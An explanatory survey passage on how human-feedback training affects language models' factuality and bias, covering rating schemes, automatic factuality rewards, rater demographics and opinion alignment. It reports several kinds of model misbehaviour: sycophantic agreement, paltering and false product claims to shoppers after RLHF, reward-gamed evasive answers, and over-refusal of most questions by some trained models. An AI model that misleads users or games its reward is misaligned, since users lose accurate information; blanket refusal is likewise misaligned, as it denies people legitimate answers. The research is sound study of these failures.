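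For the preference stage, they blame a reward that favours long, detailed answers. Each added detail is another chance to be wrong, and a single overall score gives factuality little weight. Hosking and colleagues' raters penalized factual errors less than poor formatting, so their ratings would have produced such a reward.

Human ratings do not explain the whole decline. Most of the fall between the first and third rows came from imitation, before any preference training. Lin and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model rate its own answers, so the preferences were not human either. Meta did use human feedback for its chat version, but it used private data and made other changes, so the cause of the poor result in the last row is unclear.

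Preference training had small and mixed effects on precision, the share of claims that were supported. Precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on a set of 241 varied factual requests and fell from 54.4% to 52.9% on another set of 141. The number of false claims rose in all three sets.

### Agreement and indifference to truth

A model can also repeat a user's views back to them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger language models were more likely to give the answer a user seemed to prefer, and that models trained with RLHF did this too. Tests with neutral questions would miss this problem, because it appears only when the prompt reveals the user's view. A model could improve on TruthfulQA and still repeat the same misconceptions when a user asserts them.

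Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested a related claim, DeVilling's view that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. They compare a model's explicit statements with its "internal belief", by which they mean the probability it gives to a statement when they put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - \left|r(p, y)\right|$$

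where p is that probability, y is 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it, and r is the correlation between them. If a model asserts everything equally often whatever the probability, the correlation is zero and the index is 1. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it found probable would score close to 0, the same as an honest one, because its statements would still depend on the truth. The index measures indifference, and the sign of r distinguishes honesty from lying.

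The main experiment used an imaginary shop. A user wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sees only the prices. The assistant has a table that may list the feature as present in the cheapest product, list it as absent, or give no information about it. The figures below show how often a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

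| What the table told the assistant | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions changed much less than its claims to users, so Liang and colleagues conclude that its claims had become less dependent on the information it had, and that it had not become confused about the products.

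The researchers also counted misleading forms of speech, including "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, an adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after the training and did more damage to users' choices. This evidence is weaker because such speech is much harder to identify than an invented product feature. The researchers relied on an AI judge to label it, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

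Liang and colleagues took the trained models from their earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), whose "RLHF" used ratings from a larger Llama model playing the customer instead of human ratings. The simulated customer compared two conversations and chose the better one before finding out whether the product met its needs. It had no access to the facts, so the share of raters who check, as defined in the hedged-answer example, was zero. The experiment shows what training can do under those conditions, but it does not measure what happens when raters can look things up or when shopping is a small part of the training data.

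Its effects were smaller outside the shop. The four misleading forms of speech increased by roughly 8 to 10% on a broader set of advice tasks, compared with up to 58% in the shop. *RLHS* reports that the average score on a separate set of hallucination tests fell only from 0.44 to 0.43.

A follow-up with people suggests the simulated ratings were realistic in one respect. Participants who shopped with the RLHF-trained model rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average straight after the conversation. The average fell to 2.65 once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Developers who collect ratings at the end of a conversation would get the higher average.

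### A reward for changing minds

Research on political persuasion also tests what happens when developers optimize for a human reaction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them of a given position. Participants stated their opinions before and after the conversation. The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims the models had made.

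The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. Nobody rated the replies, whereas in ordinary RLHF raters may take accuracy into account. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method, called best-of-N selection, left the language model's parameters unchanged.

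Selection raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 percentage points on average, and of models already trained by companies such as OpenAI by 0.6 points. Models instructed to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that increased persuasiveness also systematically reduced accuracy.

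Both methods led the models to make more factual claims. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. In *FLAME*, rewarding detail similarly produced biographies with more statements, including more false ones. The models may run out of well-supported facts and fill the rest of the answer with weaker ones, though neither paper tests this directly. The persuasion study is indirect evidence about ordinary RLHF, and is most relevant when raters choose whichever answer convinces them.

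### How refusals change the score

Whether a model looks more or less truthful also depends on how a test treats unanswered questions. Wei and colleagues' results for two models from 2024 illustrate this:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly, but Claude gave far fewer wrong answers and was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Claude scores −7.2 per 100 questions and GPT-4o scores −22.6. Claude scores higher as long as a wrong answer loses more than about 0.38 points. Someone using the answers to prompt their own research might accept the additional wrong answers, but someone copying them into a medical record should not.

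The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o, because the contractors had chosen questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. Still, it shows how differently two assistants can handle a question they are likely to get wrong. Both companies used human feedback, so training on ratings does not by itself determine how often a model declines to answer.

A score that leaves out refusals can make a cautious model look more knowledgeable than it is. Amatya and colleagues found an example in KnowRL, a training method that uses automatic rewards. The published model's SimpleQA score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, but the model declined most of the questions, and the score counted only those it attempted. Making fewer false statements by abstaining is still progress for users, but it differs from learning more answers, and a single percentage can't distinguish the two.

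### Why newer scores don't isolate the ratings

Developers now publish test results with their new models, often in documents called system cards. Anthropic, for example, stated that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Such a figure does not show whether human ratings caused the change, because successive models can also differ in their pretraining text, example answers, AI feedback and verifiable rewards. Access to a search engine also makes results harder to interpret, because a model can then find answers that it did not learn in training.

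Independent tests don't rely on the developer's own measurements, but they too usually start from the finished model. Their scores also depend on how answers are checked. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the source of evidence, the number of facts expected or the language model used as judge affected the results more than any of the five training methods they compared. Hallucination rates from different tests may therefore differ even if the models are equally accurate.

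To measure the effect of human ratings, a developer would have to train copies of one model that differ only in those ratings, then give them the same questions, sources and rules for declining to answer. If one copy were trained on ratings from people who had checked the facts, the developer could also separate the effect of human judgement from the effect of poorly informed judgement.

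## Tests of rating schemes built to reward accuracy

Researchers have tried to make a model's reward depend more on truth by changing what raters see, which questions they answer and when they answer them, and by replacing raters' scores with automatic ones.

### Evidence beside the answer

Raters often lack the time to check an answer, so one remedy is to have the model do the searching. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links and copy passages as references, and it then wrote its answer from those passages. Raters compared pairs of answers with their references attached, so they could check a claim against a passage without doing their own research.

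The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, better than GPT-3 on both measures. When asked about smashing a mirror, it warned that you might cut yourself. Nakano and colleagues did not directly measure whether invented details had become rarer, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot.

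Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, gave raters a narrower task. Their model, GopherCite, attached a quotation to each answer, and the software forced the quotation to match its source word for word. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, then chose the answer they preferred. The table shows how often answers passed both checks.

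| How GopherCite produced the answer | Short factual questions | Requests for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of well-rated examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, with the reward model choosing among 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, with the reward model choosing among 64 (factual) or 16 (explanation) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

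Reference answers from the dataset, shown with their evidence, passed 83.5% of the time on the factual questions. With only about 120 questions of each type, small differences in the table mean little, but the gains from human preferences are large. When the model declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which its answers had the lowest reward scores, more than 90% of its remaining factual answers and more than 80% of its remaining explanations passed.

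On TruthfulQA, however, GopherCite did not improve at all. A quotation can support a false answer if the source is wrong or describes a fictional world. Menick and colleagues told raters to reject answers they knew to be false, but this doesn't catch false answers that a rater doesn't recognize. They also passed search results to the model without judging how trustworthy the sources were. Nakano and colleagues, by contrast, asked for trustworthy references in WebGPT's instructions, and they give this as one reason for its better result. WebGPT still sometimes relied on bad sources, and it told one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

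Whether a rater catches the false reply about Swiss women's suffrage depends on what the model quotes. If it quoted a sentence saying that Swiss men rejected the proposal in 1959, a rater would see the conflict. If it quoted only that Switzerland held a referendum on women's suffrage that year, a hurried rater might let the reply pass. If it quoted a blog that gave 1959 as the year women won the vote, the quotation would support the false reply. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards models for picking references that raters will find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

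Sparrow, a dialogue system described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), writes a search query based on the conversation. Google returns page titles and fragments of text, which enter the conversation before Sparrow replies. The interface can show readers those same fragments as evidence, which leaves less room for selective quotation. But Sparrow still writes the query, and a fragment may leave out an important sentence from the page.

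### Smaller questions and later ones

An overall preference doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong. If a ten-sentence answer loses a comparison because one sentence is false, training makes the whole answer less likely, including the nine true sentences. If raters mark errors sentence by sentence, the developer can train a separate reward model on those marks and penalize only the false sentence. Raters still have to find the error, and marking every sentence takes longer.

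Raters' accuracy marks can affect training only if the reward uses them. WebGPT's raters could annotate answers in more detail, but Nakano and colleagues used only the overall comparisons in training. OpenAI later left InstructGPT's hallucination box out of training in much the same way. Menick and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the two checks as well as the preference.

With a rubric, an expert looks up the facts once and all the raters use them. A rubric for the Swiss question could require the year 1971, so a rater who knew nothing about Switzerland could reject 1959. But the rubric would not cover the error in the reply that dated 1971 to "just over thirty years ago", unless the expert had foreseen that mistake. The weights can also favor a wrong answer. If the right year earns two points, and clarity, tone and useful detail earn one each, a polished reply with the wrong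 year earns three points and beats a bare "1971" that earns only the two for the year.

Another aid is a critique, a list of suspected errors that a second model writes for the rater to check. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are false, and the critic flags 8 of them but also 18 of the 90 correct ones. A rater who investigates all 26 flags can find most of the false answers with about a quarter of the checking, but one who simply trusts the critic rejects 18 correct answers along with the 8 false ones. Such trust is a real concern because people's labels moved towards a model's suggestions in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

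*RLHS*, the paper behind the simulated shop, proposes collecting feedback after the rater has seen the real or simulated consequences of the advice. Ratings in the shop fell sharply once buyers knew what they had bought, which is a good reason to wait. But the researchers knew what every product could do. To simulate the consequences of a wrong date or a misdescribed law, someone has to know that it is wrong. Many falsehoods also never cause the user any trouble that would affect a rating.

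### Scoring without raters

If claims can be checked automatically, a developer may not need raters to compare answers. Tian and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with a method called FactTune. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, FactTune scores a model's own answers with FActScore, pairs better answers with worse ones, and trains the model on the pairs by direct preference optimization. In *EvidenceRL* (2026), Tamo, Lu and colleagues cite FactTune as evidence that automatic factuality scores can work better than human-labelled rewards.

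For short questions with known answers, the reward can be simpler. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, with a language model as the grader. This puts into training the penalty for errors that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and computes

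$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model answers a question four times, twice wrongly and twice with "I don't know". If every response except a correct answer got −1, all four would get the same reward and the model would learn nothing. With the three-way reward, the mean is −0.5, so abstaining has an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer has −1. If instead one response is correct and three are abstentions, the mean is 0.25 and abstaining has an advantage of about −0.58. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions where its attempts fail.

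The results below are for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and access to retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF baseline | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two-way reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by almost two thirds compared with the untrained model and increased correct answers. Without retrieved documents, however, correct answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, so the whole benefit there came from declining questions the model would have got wrong.

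The choice of grader matters as much as the design of the reward. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined to answer nearly every question. On their main set of questions, it answered 3.6% wrongly and, by their scoring, almost none correctly.

EvidenceRL adds a reward for agreeing with the evidence. A separate model estimates whether a passage supports or contradicts the answer's reasoning, and the grounding score is the probability of support minus the probability of contradiction. Tamo and colleagues compare the reasoning with one section of evidence at a time, use the strongest result, whether support or contradiction, and weight grounding twice as heavily as correctness. In a test on 1,000 heart patients' records, the share of a small Llama model's diagnoses that were both correct and clearly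 supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%.

The grounding reward led to better-supported reasoning but slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy, which scored 54.5 with it and 57.5 when training rewarded correctness without it. Training can also overfit to the model that scores support. Across five models, the share of correct, supported diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 percentage points when measured with the scoring model used in training, and by 1 to 16 points with an independent one. Tamo and colleagues suggest that the independent model's lack of medical training explains part of the difference.

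The grounding reward depends on reliable evidence. If a patient's record contains an error, a model can earn a high score for reasoning consistently from that error.

### Five methods put to an independent test

Published gains like these usually come from the method's inventors, and each team uses its own model, questions and scoring. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for improving factuality, first matching the original experiments as closely as they could and then using one shared model. They could not fully reproduce any method's published results.

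| Method | What training rewards | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Share of supported claims, for factual requests | Biographies improved by 2.6 points over standard training, against 5.6 published; the claim of no loss in helpfulness failed |
| FactAlign | Supported claims, with labels for whole answers and single sentences | The released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points; a retrained one lost 2.6 |
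| KnowRL | Correct answers and refusals, plus format and factual reasoning | The released model's score rose, but it declined 93% of 500 questions and its correct answers fell from nine to two |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims, with a small bonus for relevance | Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two tests, against about 20 published |
| FAITH | Correct answers and suitable refusals, given an estimate of what the model knows | An average gain of 0.3 points, against 1.2 published for a comparable version; the model never refused |

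Some of these failures are weak evidence against the method itself. The FactGRPO run used about a tenth of the training in the published version, and the retrained FactAlign lacked a set of general preference data used in the original. FactAlign's released model is the best case in the table for sentence-level labels, with 19% fewer unsupported claims per answer and 6% more supported ones. Its labels came from an automatic checker, so the result doesn't measure what human sentence-by-sentence ratings would achieve.

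Amatya and colleagues compared the methods by applying each one to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model and testing it on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, biographies and general factual requests. Overall, no method significantly outperformed the original model. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO and FAITH lost about 18 and 25 percentage points, respectively.

Two gains were statistically significant, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH had higher precision because it replied in about three words, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO's combined score for precision and recall rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers slightly raised the number of facts expected in a full answer.

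FactGRPO's results on SimpleQA show that a model's score can rise even as the model gets worse. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, while refusals fell from 81.2% to 41.4%. Wrong answers must therefore have risen from 15.4% to 53.4%, or about 21 more errors for each additional correct answer. Nearly all of this change came from supervised fine-tuning rather than the reinforcement learning that followed. The same was true of the other methods for which the researchers tested the supervised stage separately.

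The reward formula is part of the explanation, because it can favor an answer that avoids the question over one that attempts it. FactGRPO's main term is S/(1+T) for an answer with S supported claims out of T, and relevance adds at most 0.1 in the released settings. A biography with 10 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.48, or 0.58 with the full relevance bonus. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. That answer scored 0.93 on the main term.

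Among methods that wrote at length, the share of biographies with true but irrelevant claims ranged from 36% for FactGRPO to 46%, so FactGRPO's reward can't be the only cause. Filtering out such claims lowered precision, but the measured drop is an upper bound. Two of the researchers checked a sample of claims by hand and, where they agreed with each other, confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals.

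These results come from one fairly small model. Amatya and colleagues trained adapters (small sets of added parameters) instead of the whole model, trained with each method only once and used less training than the original papers. Larger models or longer training might give different results. The starting model was already a finished assistant, so the comparison shows whether these methods improve such a model further. It doesn't show whether an automatic factuality reward is better or worse than human preferences for training a model from the beginning. The five methods didn't include TruthRL or EvidenceRL.

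### What people still decide

Automatic scoring removes the rater who compares two answers, but someone must still choose the evidence for checking claims. In the main comparison, Amatya and colleagues used web search results. When they checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead, it supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. This change moved FactGRPO from slightly below the starting model to significantly above it. Both sources can mislead, since a web search can turn up a false page and a Wikipedia article leaves out many true facts.

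Someone must also decide what is relevant, such as whether a biography of a singer needs a sentence about her record label. The two researchers who checked claims by hand had written rules for such cases, including one to choose "irrelevant" when in doubt, but they still disagreed on about 16% of claims. A language model can apply the rules to large numbers of claims, but people have to write them and check whether the model applies them well enough.

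*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test whether a model can stand in for human annotators. At least three people label 50 to 100 examples, and the test checks whether the model's labels match the group's at least as well as those of a randomly chosen member. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The test suits questions of relevance, where the developer wants to capture people's views. For questions of fact, a model that shares the annotators' misconceptions could also pass, so the paper's version for comparison with a single expert seems safer.

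The penalty for an error is the least technical choice of all. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of success earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher unless the model is more than two thirds sure. In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. With the paper's own settings and its initial supervised stage, it refused about 0.2%, so the penalty alone does not determine behaviour.

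Wei, Yang and colleagues varied the reward for declining to answer while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1. The last two columns give the resulting models' scores per 100 questions, with one point added for each correct answer and one or three points deducted for each error.

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
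|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The researchers recommend a reward of 0, which is best if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good. If an error does more than about 1.7 points of harm, the more cautious model is better. No automatic checker can work out how much harm an error does just from whether the answers are true.

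## Biased content: whose judgements are learned and what changes in the output

A checker can look up a date in an encyclopedia, but no reference work can settle whether a joke is insulting or a summary of the abortion debate is fair. On such questions the reward model learns only from the raters' own judgements, so the choice of raters matters a great deal.

### Who the raters are

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to the roughly 40 contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers, and 19 replied. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. About half the contractors didn't reply, so the whole team may have looked different. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*,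 observe that most collections of human preferences since InstructGPT have come without such figures.

For legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire contractors by demographic group. It asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about, and took their replies into account. It also looked for candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels of sensitive text, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. This cutoff should remove careless candidates, but it also removes careful ones who disagree with the researchers about what is offensive.

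The views of raters, researchers and customers all affected the training. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases, and customers wrote most of the prompts used for comparisons. Many of those customers came off a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues say they don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

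To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons. Two of the 19 contractors who answered a survey identified as Black. If that share held for the whole team, a Black rater would have judged only about one in ten of the comparisons that concerned Black people. With five raters per comparison, at least one Black rater would have judged 43% of them, though the other four could outvote a single Black rater. The researchers suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group.

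### Do different people rate differently?

A narrow group of raters is a problem only if other people would have chosen differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, tested this by having 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had deliberately provoked a chatbot. They then dropped 19 raters for poor work. Raters answered 16 questions about matters such as harm, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the conversation was counted as unsafe for that rater.

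Google's in-house safety specialists also judged the conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the specialists found unsafe what the crowd found safe. The specialists also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have applied a stricter standard or noticed harms that ordinary raters missed. The ratings alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

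Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed, but their ranking depended on how agreement was measured. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, a standard measure of agreement. White raters were the most likely to give the most popular answer, and multiracial raters the least. These groups had between 13 and 25 members, a small basis for conclusions about whole populations. Aroyo and colleagues also collected ratings of 990 conversations from people in India and the United States, but they mainly analysed the American set.

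Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited much more widely. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose. The researchers asked them to include conversations about their values and about matters that people around them dispute. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good, so the scores record their own preferences rather than how well they applied a company's rules.

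The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model dropped seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model gained seven in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot from sample to sample. People in different places also ask about different things, which Kirk and colleagues partly corrected for by using equal numbers of each type of conversation. But preferences differed even among people who had asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

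Before the conversations, participants had rated the importance of various qualities in a language model on a scale of 0 to 100. The averages for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with fairly little disagreement. The average for reflecting the participants' own values was 54, and the ratings varied widely, a disagreement that extra time to check facts won't settle.

### Whose opinions the models match

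Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine language models with the American public. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, on topics from guns to personal relationships. For each question, they took the probabilities that a model gave to the options and compared them with the answers of the public and of 60 groups within it. The similarity on one question is

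$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as one step, and moving on to "not at all" counts as more. The final score is the average over all questions.

This score rewards a model for matching the spread of opinion in a group as well as its most common view. Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that always chooses the first option has a W of 1.0 and scores 0.67. A model that chooses at random has a W of 0.5 and scores 0.83, although its answers reflect no opinion.

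The table compares two OpenAI models, one with pretraining only and one also trained with RLHF.

| Group of US adults | davinci (pretrained) | text-davinci-003 (after RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The pretrained model matched moderates best and was about equally close to liberals and conservatives. The RLHF model matched liberals best, but it matched every group, including liberals, less well than the pretrained model did. It usually assigned more than 99% probability to one option, as in a question on whether people approved of Joe Biden, and no large group of people is that unanimous. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common answers instead, it came close to liberals and moderates. One would expect this pattern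 if training turns a majority preference among raters into near-certainty.

It is unclear whether the models learned these opinions from their raters. OpenAI's tuned models best matched the views of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, and InstructGPT's raters were also well educated. Santurkar and colleagues point out this similarity but warn that OpenAI has not disclosed who rated its commercial models. Also, more than two fifths of the InstructGPT raters who gave their nationality were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and it would be odd for their personal politics to produce the views of wealthy American liberals. The instructions, the example answers or the raters' sense of what the company wanted could explain the models' opinions equally well.

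Human feedback doesn't always have this effect. A model from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, was also trained on human feedback, but its opinions remained similar to those of pretrained models. None of the nine models, including those trained without human feedback, matched the opinions of people over 65, Mormons or widowed people well, so that gap must come partly from the pretraining text.

The multiple-choice format is another limitation, because a model that has to pick an option may pick the liberal one but write a balanced reply when a user asks the same question in conversation. The RLHF model was also not liberal on every topic, since its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

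### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang studied how training affects people who speak other varieties of English, speak another language or live outside the West. They compared four open chat assistants with their pretrained models and, where the developers had released it, the intermediate version produced by supervised fine-tuning. Only one of the four, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, had learned from human preferences. The others learned from GPT-4's preferences, so most of these results reflect the whole process of making an assistant and can't be attributed to human raters.

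To test dialects, the researchers gave models transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to a secret word and the other guesses, and had the models guess the word. Before any further training, the models guessed 5 to 8% of the words, with little difference between speakers from the United States, Nigeria and India. Training on example answers then raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. The largest gap between dialects in any model was 17.1 points. The preference stage changed the results much less.

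Everyone gained, but Americans gained most. The model serves a Nigerian user better than the pretrained model did, but not as well as it serves an American paying the same subscription.

The developers were building assistants for English, yet after training, reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never fell significantly. Ryan and colleagues traced part of this to the unintended presence of other languages in the training data. About 13% of the example answers for one assistant, Tülu, were not in English, although its developers had meant to train it on English. Only 71 of Tülu's examples were in Bengali, and every assistant became worse at finding answers in Bengali passages after training.

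On survey questions about world affairs, training moved the models' answers towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2's answers had been 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian answers than to American ones, while Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to American ones. Its closeness to American opinion relative to German or Australian opinion did not change significantly. Meta had not released the version from before the preference stage, so one can't tell how much of the shift the raters caused.

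Another test shows that a bias in a reward model does not always carry over to the language model. Ryan and colleagues had the Starling reward model, which had learned from GPT-4's preferences, score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. For the countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017, the reward model's ranking closely matched American opinion, with a correlation of 0.93. But the language model trained on those rewards roughly kept the ranking of the pretrained model it came from.

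The researchers' explanation is that questions about countries rarely came up in the preference training, so the reward model did not influence those answers. If that is right, fair-minded raters also can't correct a prejudice about a country, a religion or a dialect unless a prompt in the training data brings it out.

### Toxicity and stereotypes

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT's toxicity by having it continue the beginnings of sentences, some of them rude. An automatic tool scored the continuations, and raters judged a sample. When the prompt asked for polite and respectful text, InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's. With no such request, the difference disappeared. When the prompt asked for biased text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

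So the training had made the model better at following instructions, both good and bad. This is consistent with raters putting helpfulness first. Raters ticked the form's item on protected classes too rarely for the researchers to find a significant difference between the models. The version trained only on example answers was the least toxic, but raters liked its continuations least. The researchers suspect that it wrote very short or broken text, which would be inoffensive but useless.

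For stereotypes, the researchers used pairs of sentences designed to reveal bias, such as two that differ only in a pronoun. They turned the probabilities of the two sentences into an entropy

$$H = -P_1\log_2 P_1 - P_2\log_2 P_2$$

which is 1 if the model finds both equally likely and falls towards 0 as it favours one. By this measure InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. When the prompt told it to be respectful, it was *more* biased.

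That last result is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a model that gives 90% to the stereotyped sentence has the same entropy, 0.47 bits, as one that gives 90% to the other sentence. Ouyang and colleagues note that the instructed models were more certain of their choices whether or not these were stereotyped. The apparent increase in bias may therefore be another case of RLHF making probabilities more extreme. Still, training on general preferences did not make the models indifferent between such sentences.

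In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) report strong evidence from three experiments that RLHF-trained models can avoid harmful output when instructed to. The ability appeared in models with 22 billion parameters and typically improved with size and with more RLHF. They attribute it to large models learning how to follow instructions and what concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination mean.

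InstructGPT's largest version had 175 billion parameters, so it should have had this ability. It did on toxicity but not on stereotypes, at least as measured by entropy, and the different tests probably account for much of the disagreement. Later papers have questioned both parts of the claim. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the size threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues, based on models' behaviour and internal states, that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves.

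Even the favourable result depends on somebody telling the model to avoid bias. A developer can add that instruction to every conversation, but a manager who asks for a reference letter is unlikely to add "and don't describe her differently because she is a woman".

### Prejudice that depends on dialect

An instruction to be respectful also assumes that the prejudice would appear as disrespect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which Hofmann and colleagues later published in *Nature*, looked for less visible prejudice. The study adapted the matched-guise technique from research on attitudes to language. In the original version, listeners hear recordings of one speaker reading the same passage in two accents or languages, believe they are hearing two people, and judge each person's character. Since the speaker and the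 content are the same, any difference in the judgements comes from attitudes to the way of speaking.

Hofmann and colleagues did this with written text. They gave language models passages in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the writer was like. The prompts never mentioned race. For a word such as "lazy", the comparison comes down to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{lazy} \mid \text{text in African American English})}{P(\text{lazy} \mid \text{text in standard English})}$$

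A positive score means the dialect makes the model more likely to call the writer lazy. For example, if the model gave "lazy" a probability of 3% after the dialect text and 2% after the other text, the score would be log(3/2), or about 0.41. The same method works if "lazy" is replaced with the name of an occupation or a verdict.

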